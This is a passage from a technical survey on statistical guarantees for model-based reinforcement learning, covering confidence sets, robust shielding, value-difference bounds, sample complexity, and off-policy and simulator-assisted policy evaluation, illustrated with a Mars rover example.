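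But separate choices may not be possible together. Suppose the first crossing succeeds if a plan arrives, with probability p, and the second succeeds if the radio channel stays free, with probability 1 − p. The data put p between 0.353 and 0.447. A rectangular adversary uses p = 0.353 on the first stretch and p = 0.447 on the second, which gives a value of 1.95. But p must be the same on both stretches, and the worst single choice, 0.353, gives a value of 2.28. The rectangular guarantee is therefore valid but lower than necessary.

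Engineers often know that some probabilities are linked. If they know that two crossings have the same chance of success, they can pool the 2,000 trials into one interval and give it the whole failure probability. In the earlier example, this raises the Clopper–Pearson guarantee from 1.33 to 1.43.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, extend this to probabilities that are related but not equal. In their example, a controller reaches a Mars rover through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of getting through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position and are known, and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. An interval from l to u for one position then becomes a constraint on the reliabilities:

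l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

Schnitzer and colleagues collect these constraints from all positions and keep only the reliability values that satisfy every one. If all the intervals are right, the true reliabilities satisfy every constraint, so combining the constraints does not increase the probability that the guarantee fails. The remaining values also limit the chance of success at positions the rover has never visited.

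The region isn't rectangular, so they enlarge it into one a planner can handle. The version they recommend finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region and uses them as the ends of a new interval, narrower than the original. They tested it on the policy that is best in the true environment, using 100,000 simulated runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. In their smallest Mars rover problem, which has about 192,000 states and six unknown parameters, the original intervals gave a guaranteed probability of success of 0, even after pooling. The narrower intervals gave 0.488, with an upper limit of 0.515. In their smallest aircraft problem, the guarantee rose only from 0.67 to 0.72.

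These gains depend on having the right formulas. If the formulas are right, the probability that no reliabilities satisfy all the constraints is at most δ. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence that the formulas are wrong, and return to the original intervals. But wrong formulas can also leave a nonempty region, and the resulting bound is then not guaranteed to hold.

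### Transitions that never appear in the data

A transition that never appears in the data may be impossible or just rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the fact that a transition with probability p is absent from y samples with probability (1 − p)^y. If p is 0.001, 1,000 samples miss it 37% of the time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 trials runs from 0 to 0.0037.

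Over a short horizon this does little harm. If the rover risks one such transition at each of six steps, the chance that it ever happens is at most about 2.2%, and the robust calculation accounts for this. But if the rover keeps driving until something stops it, even a tiny chance per step of falling into a crevasse makes a fall certain eventually. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that it ever does is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can show which case holds.

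Guarantees over an unlimited horizon therefore need an assumption from outside the data. Some researchers assume that they know which successors are possible after each action. For the satellite's decision this is reasonable, since it either sends a plan or doesn't. Others assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can happen at all. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to use it. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another successor. (Meggendorfer and colleagues print the condition as a sum greater than p_min, which must be a slip, because a single common successor would usually satisfy it.)

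The smaller p_min is, the more data this takes. To have less than a 5% chance of missing a given successor, we need 299 samples if its probability is at least 0.01, and 2,995 if it is at least 0.001. We can't confirm p_min from the data, since a transition rarer than p_min may not have shown up.

Lu and Yi work with discounted rewards, so the distant future hardly counts, and assume only a limit on the number of possible successors. Their confidence set contains the models for which the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the model is small. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite for any model that gives an unseen successor positive probability, so using it would exclude all such models.

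### Blocking unsafe actions

The same worst-case calculation can limit risk while an agent is still learning. A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Most shields require the true transition probabilities, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build theirs from a confidence set. The user sets a limit on the probability of breaking a safety rule. For each state, their method computes the lowest risk any policy can achieve under the worst model in the set.

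The agent starts with the user's limit as its risk allowance. Before each action, it assigns every possible next state an allowance no lower than that state's lowest achievable risk. The shield permits the action only if the average of these allowances, under the worst transition probabilities in the set, is no more than the current allowance. If the set contains the true model, the expected allowance never grows, so the total risk stays within the user's limit.

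Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in two versions of each of three simulated environments, at 95% confidence, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small or moderate samples, a shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often broke the safety limit, while the robust shields kept to it. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to check a small risk, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. With little data the robust shields earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build one.

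In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent explores. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data about it, so the interval never narrows and the action stays blocked, even if its true risk is 10%. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random.

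Their robust shields did not always make policies safer. In a simulated aircraft problem, the final policy under their default settings was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. When no action meets the limit, their shield allows those closest to the safest one, and their default intervals come from a method without a statistical guarantee. They also suggest that the agent found a fairly safe route early, and that the shield then kept it there because it had too little data about the alternatives.

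## Measuring only the errors that change the value

The third approach measures only how much the model's errors change a policy's predicted value. A confidence set, by contrast, allows for error in every transition probability, including those that don't affect the agent's rewards. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, point out that the first bound on the value lost by planning with an inaccurate model, which Whitt proved in 1978, already required accuracy only in a few places. This is their reply to sceptics who think a model must match reality everywhere before its policy can be good.

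### The value-difference identity

Let V_t(s) be the reward that a policy π can expect in the true environment from state s at step t until the end of the episode, and let V̂_t(s) be the model's prediction of it. The model's rewards and transition probabilities are R̂ and T̂. In either world, the expected reward from s is the reward for the next action a plus whatever the agent can expect from the next state on. We subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract the average of V̂_{t+1} under the true probabilities:

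V_t(s) − V̂_t(s) = [ R − R̂ + Σ_s′ (T − T̂)(s′ | s, a) · V̂_{t+1}(s′) ] + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ V_{t+1}(s′) − V̂_{t+1}(s′) ]

The first bracket is the error made at this step. The rest is the same gap one step later, averaged over the states to which the true environment moves. We can expand that gap in the same way until the episode ends and there is nothing left to earn. This gives

V(π) − V̂(π) = Σ_t E[ R − R̂ + Σ_s′ (T − T̂)(s′ | s_t, a_t) · V̂_{t+1}(s′) ]

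where V̂(π) is the policy's predicted value and E averages over the states and actions that π meets in the true environment. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this form in *Dual-Frontier*, a paper about when an agent can trust a learned model. The exact simulation lemma in Jamieson's lecture is a close relative.

We can check it on the rover that has to cross two stretches of ground to earn 10. The model gives each crossing a 0.4 chance of success, so it predicts a value of 1.6. Suppose the true chances are 0.5 and 0.35, so the true value is 1.75. On the first stretch the model's chance is 0.1 too low, and success there is worth 4 in the model, so the error contributes 0.4. On the second stretch the model's chance is 0.05 too high and success is worth 10, but the rover gets that far only half the time, so the error contributes −0.25. The sum is 0.15, which equals the difference between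 1.75 and 1.6. Any bound that takes absolute values ignores the fact that the two errors partly cancel.

The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* prove a second version of the identity that instead averages over the states the model visits and weights the errors by the true values V. Both versions are exact. The first is more useful for testing, because an engineer can compute V̂ but doesn't know V.

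A bound follows from the fact that T and T̂ both sum to 1. Adding a constant to V̂ changes nothing in the sum, so we can subtract the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. What remains is never larger than half the range of V̂, and the absolute differences between T and T̂ add up to twice the total variation. Therefore

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ Σ_t E[ |R − R̂| + range(V̂_{t+1}) · TV(T, T̂) ]

If the rewards are exact and we know only that they lie between 0 and R̄ and that the total variation never exceeds κ, this bound is κR̄h(h − 1)/2, which grows quadratically in h, as Mastin and Jaillet's bound does. It improves on theirs when the range of V̂ is small. If every next state is worth between 100 and 101, the range is at most 1, however large the rewards are.

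A lower bound on one policy's value requires only the errors weighted by that policy's V̂. A bound on the value loss must also cover the best policy, which is unknown, so Zhu and colleagues take the largest error over all policies under consideration.

### Tiny errors that matter and huge ones that don't

Zhu and colleagues give two small examples to show that prediction error is a poor guide to decisions. In the first, an agent chooses between two actions and earns a reward if the action succeeds. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5, which the model predicts correctly. Action B succeeds with probability 0.495, but the model predicts 0.505. The model's error in total variation is only 0.01, yet the planner picks B, the worse action. Any error, however small, can cause the same mistake if the two actions' success probabilities are close enough.

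The wrong choice lowers the value by only 0.05, though. A small error can reverse a ranking, but the loss is still small in proportion to the reward at stake, as the bounds on value loss require. So the example is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that B is better than A, but much less of one for someone who can tolerate a small loss.

In the second example, the next state consists of two yes-or-no variables. One determines the reward, and the model predicts it perfectly. The other, which for a rover might be the colour of the dust on its wheels, has no effect on anything, and the model always gets it wrong. The true and predicted distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation is 1, the maximum. Every policy has exactly the value the model predicts, because V̂ doesn't depend on the second variable and the weighted errors cancel. The bound by range and total variation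 allows an error as large as the whole reward, so only the weighted sum in the identity shows that the model is good enough.

A model can predict the right value for some policy and still lead to a bad one. In another of their examples, the first action always succeeds and the second always fails, but the model predicts the reverse. A policy that chooses by coin toss earns 5 on average both in reality and in the model, and the best policy in each earns 10. But the policy that looks best in the model earns nothing in reality. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also prove that a model whose optimal values are close to the true optimal values can still produce a bad policy. The identity avoids this problem because it compares the true and predicted values of the same policy.

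### Sample sizes for a single value function

Suppose V̂ is fixed and we want to test the model at one state and action. We need to estimate only the true average of V̂ over the next states, not the whole transition distribution. Each test sample gives us one number, V̂(s′), so the margin in Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of V̂ but not on the number of possible next states. For an error of at most 0.05 of that range, we need N = 200 · ln(2/δ) samples, or about 740 at 95% confidence.

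To get the same tolerance from the L1 distance, we need a total variation of at most 0.05, or an L1 distance of at most 0.1. With 1,024 outcomes, Weissman's inequality then requires about 143,000 samples, as in the example with ten outside variables. This is nearly 200 times as many as the direct route requires, entirely because the union bound covers about 2¹⁰²⁴ events on the L1 route and a single weighted average on the direct route.

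The rover usually has more than one function to average, because the value of each possible outside influence after a given local history depends on the rover's position and action. With 100 positions and 4 actions, there are 400 functions, all averaged over the same samples of the influence. A union bound over them raises the requirement to about 1,940 samples, and even a million functions would need only about 3,500. The direct approach also works for continuous outcomes such as arrival times, where the L1 approach fails.

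These counts are still per situation, so rare histories remain a problem. The identity, however, requires only an average over the situations that occur under π. If the test episodes come from running π, the step errors add up to the reward collected minus the reward predicted, which amounts to testing the policy directly.

### When the value function depends on the samples

An extreme case shows why Jamieson warns against computing the value function from the samples that test it. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and 740 samples. Let V̂ be 1 for every outcome that occurred in the sample and 0 for the others. The sample average of V̂ is then 1, but its true average is the share of the 1,024 outcomes that occurred in the sample, about 0.51. The error is therefore nearly 0.5, ten times the supposed margin.

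A planner does a milder version of this as a side effect of maximizing V̂. If a state looks good because a few lucky samples led to rewards, the planner picks actions that lead there, and V̂ goes up.

A held-out set avoids the problem, but it leaves less data for training, and it stops working once the test results influence the next version of the model.

Researchers who build the model from observed frequencies usually want to use every sample both to fit the model and to bound its error. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, do this by replacing V̂ with V*(s), the highest value that any policy can achieve from s in the true environment. Nobody knows this function, but it doesn't depend on the samples, so a concentration inequality applies. They prove that the error of the estimated best values lies between two expressions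 that contain only (T − T̂)V*. (A generative model, in this literature, is a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action one asks about.)

That argument shows how accurate the estimated values are. Showing that the policy computed from them is good is harder, because the policy depends on the same random draws. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, handle the dependence one state at a time. For each state s, they remove its samples from the model, suppose that an agent arriving there stops with a fixed total reward u, and solve the altered model. Its value function depends only on the samples from the other states, so we can safely average it over the samples from s.

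If u equals the original model's value for s, the altered model has the same value function as the original. We don't know that value in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues apply the union bound over a grid of candidates. Changing u never changes any state's value by more than the change in u, so the nearest grid point is close enough. A grid of M points adds only about ln M to the sample requirement.

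Zurek and Chen (2026) avoid the grid in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. They write the error they want to bound as a function that always increases with u, so its values at two points, one on each side of the correct u, bound the error everywhere between them. Zurek and Chen choose both points without using the samples from s, so they need a concentration inequality at only those two points, regardless of the accuracy or the horizon.

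### Variance and the horizon

The other improvement is in how the number of samples depends on the horizon h. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values can be as large as h. With n samples for each situation, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at each step by a quantity of order h/√n. Over h steps, these errors can add up to order h²/√n. To bring the total below ε, n has to be of order h⁴/ε², the same fourth power of h as in the corrected theorem for influence models.

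Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of V̂(s′) as well as its range. In the form that Azar and colleagues use, the one-sided margin is

√( 2σ² · ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2B · ln(1/δ) / (3n)

where σ² is the variance and B the range. If V̂ has a range of 10 but a standard deviation of only 1, then with 1,000 samples the two-sided margin at 95% is about 0.11. Hoeffding's is 0.43.

This helps because the variance can't be large at every step. The variance of an episode's total reward equals the sum of the expected one-step variances of the value function. The total reward lies between 0 and h, so its variance is at most h²/4. The sum of errors is largest when this variance is spread evenly over the h steps, which gives each step a variance of h/4 and a standard deviation of √h/2. The errors then add up to the order of h · √h/√n instead of h²/√n, and the required n falls to the order of h³/ε².

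Azar and colleagues prove this for discounted rewards, where the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) replaces h. Their key lemma is that the variance of the total reward from a state equals the one-step variance plus γ² times the expected variance from the next state on. They reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the best values from the order of H⁴/ε² to H³/ε² per state and action, ignoring logarithms. At γ = 0.99, H is 100, so this is a 100-fold reduction.

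Later work extended the H³/ε² rate from estimating values to finding a policy, and from small errors to large ones. In the table, S is the number of states.

| Result | What it guarantees | Largest ε covered | For H = 100, S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2012 | best values | 1 | 1 |
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | a policy | √(H/S) | 0.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2019 | a policy | √H | 10 |
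| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | best values and a policy | H | 100 |

The limit on ε matters because it sets a minimum sample size. The 2013 result applies only when the total number of samples is at least on the order of S² times the number of actions, which is the size of the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues removed this requirement. Their result needs a number of samples per situation that grows only with the logarithm of S, while estimating a transition distribution in L1 distance takes a number proportional to S. In a large enough environment, then, the planner can find a nearly optimal policy from a model whose transition probabilities are almost all badly wrong. This is the strongest evidence that requiring a small L1 error is stricter than necessary.

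Zurek and Chen also prove that no method that fixes the number of samples for each situation in advance can beat the rate. They report gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. Their own upper and lower bounds match "up to constant factors", but the upper bound's constant is 37², or 1,369, while the lower bound's, in the same units, is about 1/70,000. The bounds therefore establish how the sample size grows with the horizon, but not how many samples an engineer needs to collect.

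The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the matching rate for fixed-length episodes in which the agent has to explore for itself. The number of episodes needed is on the order of h³/ε² times the number of states times the number of actions.

### Training the model on value errors

If only some errors matter, it seems wasteful to train the model on log loss, which penalises all of them. Value-aware model learning instead uses a loss that compares the value of the state the model predicts with the value of the state that actually followed. The aim is a value-equivalent model, which gives the correct average of V̂ over next states but may be wrong about everything else. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of these losses, including the one used to train the game-playing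 system MuZero.

The usual way to estimate this loss from samples can give a wrong model a lower loss than the correct one. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the rover, no plan is worth 0, and the satellite sends a plan with probability 0.7. We draw one outcome from the model, take one from the data, and square the difference in value. If the model also predicts a probability of 0.7, the two outcomes differ 42% of the time and the average loss is 42. If the model predicts that a plan always comes, they differ only 30% of the time and the average loss is 30. Training therefore favours the second model, which predicts a value of 10 when the correct value is 7.

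Voelcker and colleagues prove that every sampled loss in the family has this problem when the model is random. The expected loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so training pushes the model towards too little randomness, and more data doesn't help. They correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. A model that predicts a single next state has no such variance, and they prove that it can still get one-step values right in a random environment. This helps explain why MuZero works, though random models did better in some of their experiments.

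Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, build a loss directly from the value-difference identity. The identity averages over the situations that the evaluated policy meets, but the data come from another policy. They correct for this with the coverage ratio w(s, a), which is how much more often the evaluated policy reaches a situation than the data-collecting policy did. Their loss is

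L(w, V, T̂) = E[ w(s, a) · ( Σ_x T̂(x | s, a) · V(x) − V(s′) ) ]

where E averages over the data and s′ is the state that actually followed. With the true coverage ratio and the model's own V̂, the loss multiplied by γ is exactly the error in the policy's predicted value. Neither is available before training, since the ratio depends on the true environment and V̂ on the model. So they pick a set of candidate ratios and a set of candidate value functions, and choose the model whose worst loss over all the candidates is smallest. Because the averaging comes before the absolute value, the randomness of s′ cancels out and does not distort the choice of model.

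The error in the predicted value is then at most γ times that worst loss, provided the sets contain the right ratio and the right value function. An engineer can check in advance that the second set contains V̂ for every model under consideration, but can't do the same for the ratio, because it depends on the true environment. If either function is missing, the computed bound can be too low. Larger sets make this less likely but require more data. Voloshin and colleagues also prove that if the sets contain practically every function, only the true model has zero loss, so the engineer is again fitting the whole transition distribution.

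### Rewards nobody tested

The main objection to the third approach is that it validates a model for only a limited set of value functions. Suppose the operators test the rover's model with the V̂ for one target site and then choose another site. The new V̂ may give weight to errors that didn't matter under the old one, such as an error in the chance of getting stuck on a slope the rover never had to climb before. A bound on the largest L1 error would still hold, but the operators would have to repeat the value-based test.

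The same problem can arise without any change in the rewards. Zhu and colleagues describe three actions whose probabilities of success are 0.25, close to 0.25, and 0.75. The data are enough to certify that the third action is better than the first, but not to determine whether the second is better than the first. A planner that compares thousands of policies needs the model to be accurate for the value functions of all the serious candidates.

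How much this matters depends on whether the engineer can list the possibilities in advance. With 1,000 target sites and one policy fixed for each before the test, the union bound raises the earlier figure of 740 samples per situation to about 2,100, still far below 143,000. Allowing any rewards requires much more data. Steier reports that exploring a finite environment well enough to plan for any reward chosen later takes a factor of S more episodes. To certify comparisons chosen after the test, Zhu and colleagues also go back to bounding the total variation in every situation.

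## Testing the policy instead of the model

The fourth approach leaves the model out of the guarantee. An engineer runs the policy in the true environment, records the total reward of each episode (the return) and computes a confidence bound on the average return. The bound holds no matter how the policy was found or how wrong the model behind it is. But each result covers only one policy, and getting the data requires running that policy or one that acts much like it.

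### A bound from n episodes

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the returns of n independent episodes, all between a and b, and let Ḡ be their average. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ Ḡ − (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the six-step rover problem, if the rover can collect the 10 for reaching the target only once, every return lies between −3 (six failed moves) and 10, and 254 episodes bring the margin down to 1 at 95% confidence. For the same slack, the corrected theorem for influence models needed about 640 million test episodes. The theorem limits the value loss, which direct testing can't do because the loss depends on the unknown best policy. But for a statement of the form "this policy's value is at least v", direct testing needs over two million times fewer episodes. Direct testing is also usually possible in this line of work, because the test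 episodes come from a simulator of the full environment, which can run the new policy as easily as an exploratory one.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or histories, and it depends on the horizon only through the range of the returns. The engineer doesn't need to see the policy's code. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose such tests for companies that buy a control policy from a vendor and can only send it observations and receive actions. They bound the average reward with the inequality above and the probability of failure with a Clopper–Pearson interval. After 59 episodes without a failure, for example, the failure probability is below 5% with 95% confidence. They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, because a policy could otherwise avoid every violation by ending its episodes immediately.

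Both bounds require independent episodes, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a freshly drawn starting state for each episode. Episodes run on a real rover would not be independent if its wheels wore down from one run to the next.

### Betting against a candidate value

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the most variable returns possible, so its margin is no narrower for a policy that earns nearly the same amount every time. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that, for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin in effect assumes a variance of 1/4, the maximum.

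Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower intervals by treating the problem as a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each episode, the gambler chooses a stake λ, small enough that the money can never run below zero. After a return of G, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

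1 + λ(G − m)

If the true mean is m, no strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So at 95% confidence, we can reject m once the wealth reaches 20. The interval is the set of values we haven't rejected.

Suppose a policy's returns alternate between 0.65 and 0.75, and we want to show that its value is above 0.6. With a fixed stake of 1, the wealth grows by alternating factors of 1.05 and 1.15 and passes 20 after 32 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 episodes. The strategies that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend adjust the stake to the returns seen so far, so we don't need to know the variance in advance. The gain over Hoeffding's inequality nearly vanishes if the returns are 0 or 1 about equally often, because the variance is then close to its maximum of 1/4.

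The limit on the gambler's wealth holds at all times simultaneously, so an engineer can check the bound after every episode and stop as soon as it is good enough. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't allow this.

### Reusing episodes from another policy

Running an untested policy can be expensive or dangerous. If an older policy π_b has already produced episodes, we can reweight them to estimate what π would have earned. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. When we divide the episode's probability under π by its probability under π_b, the unknown transition probabilities cancel, and the remaining ratio is the importance weight:

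w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The average of w · G over the old episodes is an unbiased estimate of V(π). The method needs no model, but it needs the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

Suppose the old policy tossed a fair coin at each of two steps to choose left or right for the rover, and the new policy always goes left. An episode in which the rover went left twice gets a weight of 2 · 2 = 4, and every other episode gets 0. Let the return be 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. If the rover went left twice in 260 of 1,000 old episodes, and reached the target in 156 of those, the estimate is 156 · 4 / 1,000 = 0.624. Weighted returns can be as large as 4, so Hoeffding's margin is 0.155 and the guaranteed value is 0.469. If the new policy had run for 1,000 episodes, the margin would have been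 0.039.

The weights grow exponentially with the horizon. Over six steps the largest weight is 64, and only one episode in 64 matches the new policy. Over 20 steps the largest weight is more than a million, and 1,000 old episodes would probably contain no match. Policies that differ only slightly have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the new policy is at most 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take any action, the weight over 20 steps can still exceed 3,000.

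Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to get a useful lower bound from such weights. They cap every weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value, and the range is now c instead of the largest possible weight. Let Y be the capped returns, Ȳ their average and u their sample variance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

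V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2u · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This holds when returns are never negative. A low cap discards real reward and a high one widens the margin, so they choose the cap, c, with one twentieth of the data and compute the bound with the rest.

They tested their lower bound on a 20-step version of mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could reach about 2.5 billion. Across 100,000 episodes, the largest weighted return was 316 and the average was 0.191. At 95% confidence, their lower bound was 0.154, compared with −5,831,000 from Hoeffding's inequality and −129,703 from the empirical Bernstein inequality.

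Their other test used a simulator of a large company's website, built from real visitor data. The policy chose between two types of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. It took 2 million episodes from the old policy to show with 95% confidence that the new one was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many, but most robots can't. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that in its test the bound stayed near zero with up to 30 episodes, and that a tight bound could take ten million episodes. The paper's alternative method assumes that similar situations have similar values, which let it do far better with 30 episodes.

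Some weights grow more slowly. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios for the actions taken so far, and stationary weighting replaces the product over past actions with the coverage ratio of the current state. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that neither is guaranteed to reduce the variance over a finite horizon. They also give conditions under which the variance with these weights grows only polynomially with the horizon, while the variance with plain weights grows exponentially. The improvement relies on the Markov property, meaning that the present state contains everything from the past that affects the future.

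Without that property, any method can face the same difficulty as importance weighting. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs a problem with three actions and at most two hidden states per step. The old policy depends on a small memory of the past but gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. The new policy's value is either 1/4 or 3/4, and any method needs exponentially many old episodes in the horizon to distinguish the two.

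### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A simulator can narrow an interval even if nobody knows how accurate it is. Suppose an engineer simulates a policy on 1,000 tasks and also runs it for real on 60 of them, picked at random. The prediction-powered estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real scores are 0.10 lower on average, the estimate is 0.70. A constant optimistic bias in the simulator does no harm, because the paired trials remove it. The estimate's precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from task to task. If real and simulated scores are equally variable, their difference varies less than the real scores only when the correlation between the two sets of scores is above one half.

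Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They measured how well one policy, trained on 200 demonstrations with a tomato, handled other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and averaged the scores over five starting positions per object. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

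With 60 paired objects and betting-based intervals at 90% confidence, the real trials alone gave an average interval width of 0.187. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced it to 0.16. Reaching that width without simulation would have required about a third more real trials, so simulation saved just over 25% of them. For a general-purpose robot policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no improvement.

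More simulation helps only up to a point. Badithela and colleagues resampled their simulated objects up to 50,000 times, but their main method stopped improving within 5,000 because the 60 real trials set a minimum interval width. Their proof assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment, the extra objects came from a separate library of 3D models, because no large collection has a physical counterpart for every model. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the widths they report. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired design for finer manipulation tasks.

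### Simulated returns that count as real

The robot study requires some real trials of the policy being evaluated. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where all the real episodes come from an older policy. It trains a generative model on half of those episodes and uses the model to simulate the new policy. On the other half, it computes the average difference between the importance-weighted real return and the simulated return from the same starting state, and adds this to the simulated average as a correction. It then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results.

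They compared this with importance weighting on real episodes alone and with a shortcut that adds simulated episodes to the data as if they were real. The table gives the widths of the 95% intervals.

| Problem | True value | Real episodes only | Simulated episodes added as real | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.51 | 1,929.7 | 54.66 (misses) | 1,918.38 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |
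| Simulated running robot | 1,975.75 | 281.88 | 151.93 (misses) | 281.81 |
| Hospital records, potassium dosing | 0.746 | 1.19 | 0.008 (misses) | 1.19 |

The shortcut produced the narrowest interval in every problem, but all of its intervals missed the true value. The corrected estimate's interval contained the true value each time, but it was much narrower than the interval from real episodes alone only in the sepsis problem. The correction still uses importance weights, and simulation can't reduce their variance. In the last two problems, resampling the real episodes instead gave slightly narrower intervals than the corrected estimate did.

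Over repeated runs, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. However, the proof applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and in practice Mandyam and colleagues cut off the largest weights without accounting for the bias this causes. They also suggest using whichever valid interval is narrower. Each interval may miss the true value 5% of the time, so choosing between them after seeing both can raise the failure rate above 5% unless the engineer splits the 5% between them first.

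*PERRY* also includes a second method, which estimates the value from one particular starting state. It builds a band that should contain 95% of the differences between a single real return and a single simulated one, and adds that band to the simulated average. But a band that contains most individual differences may not contain their average. If the simulator is exactly right in 99% of episodes and misses a loss of 100 in the other 1%, the band can have zero width even though the predicted value is too high by 1.

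Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that comparing policies by simulated returns alone can certify the wrong one with probability one. In their example, one policy is worth 0 and the other 10, but the model predicts the reverse. Each round, the engineer adds one simulated return per policy and computes confidence intervals that narrow as returns accumulate, stopping when the intervals no longer overlap. The simulated returns for a given policy are all the same, so the intervals shrink around 10 for the worthless policy and 0 for the good one. The engineer then certifies the worthless policy without having run a real episode.

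Ma and Zhao also prove that an engineer can avoid this by computing every certified number from real returns only. The model may then propose policies, generate training data and decide which policy to test next. If the model is wrong, the engineer wastes real episodes, but the certificate still holds with its stated probability. This rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Ma and Zhao point out that their counterexample rules out treating predictions as measurements, but doesn't rule out corrected uses such as the prediction-powered estimate.

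### Value errors along an episode

Direct testing is closely related to the third approach, which measures only the model errors that change the predicted value. Suppose we run a deterministic policy in the true environment and compare each step with the model's predicted values:

e_t = r_t + V̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V̂_t(s_t)

The residual e_t is the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state, minus V̂_t(s_t), the predicted value of the current state. Because the policy is deterministic, V̂_t(s_t) equals R̂ + Σ T̂ · V̂_{t+1} for the action taken. The average of e_t over the possible next states is therefore R − R̂ + Σ (T − T̂) · V̂_{t+1}, which is the step error in the value-difference identity.

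Now we add up the residuals over an episode. Every predicted value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last step is zero, so only two terms are left:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_h = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_h) − V̂₁(s₁)

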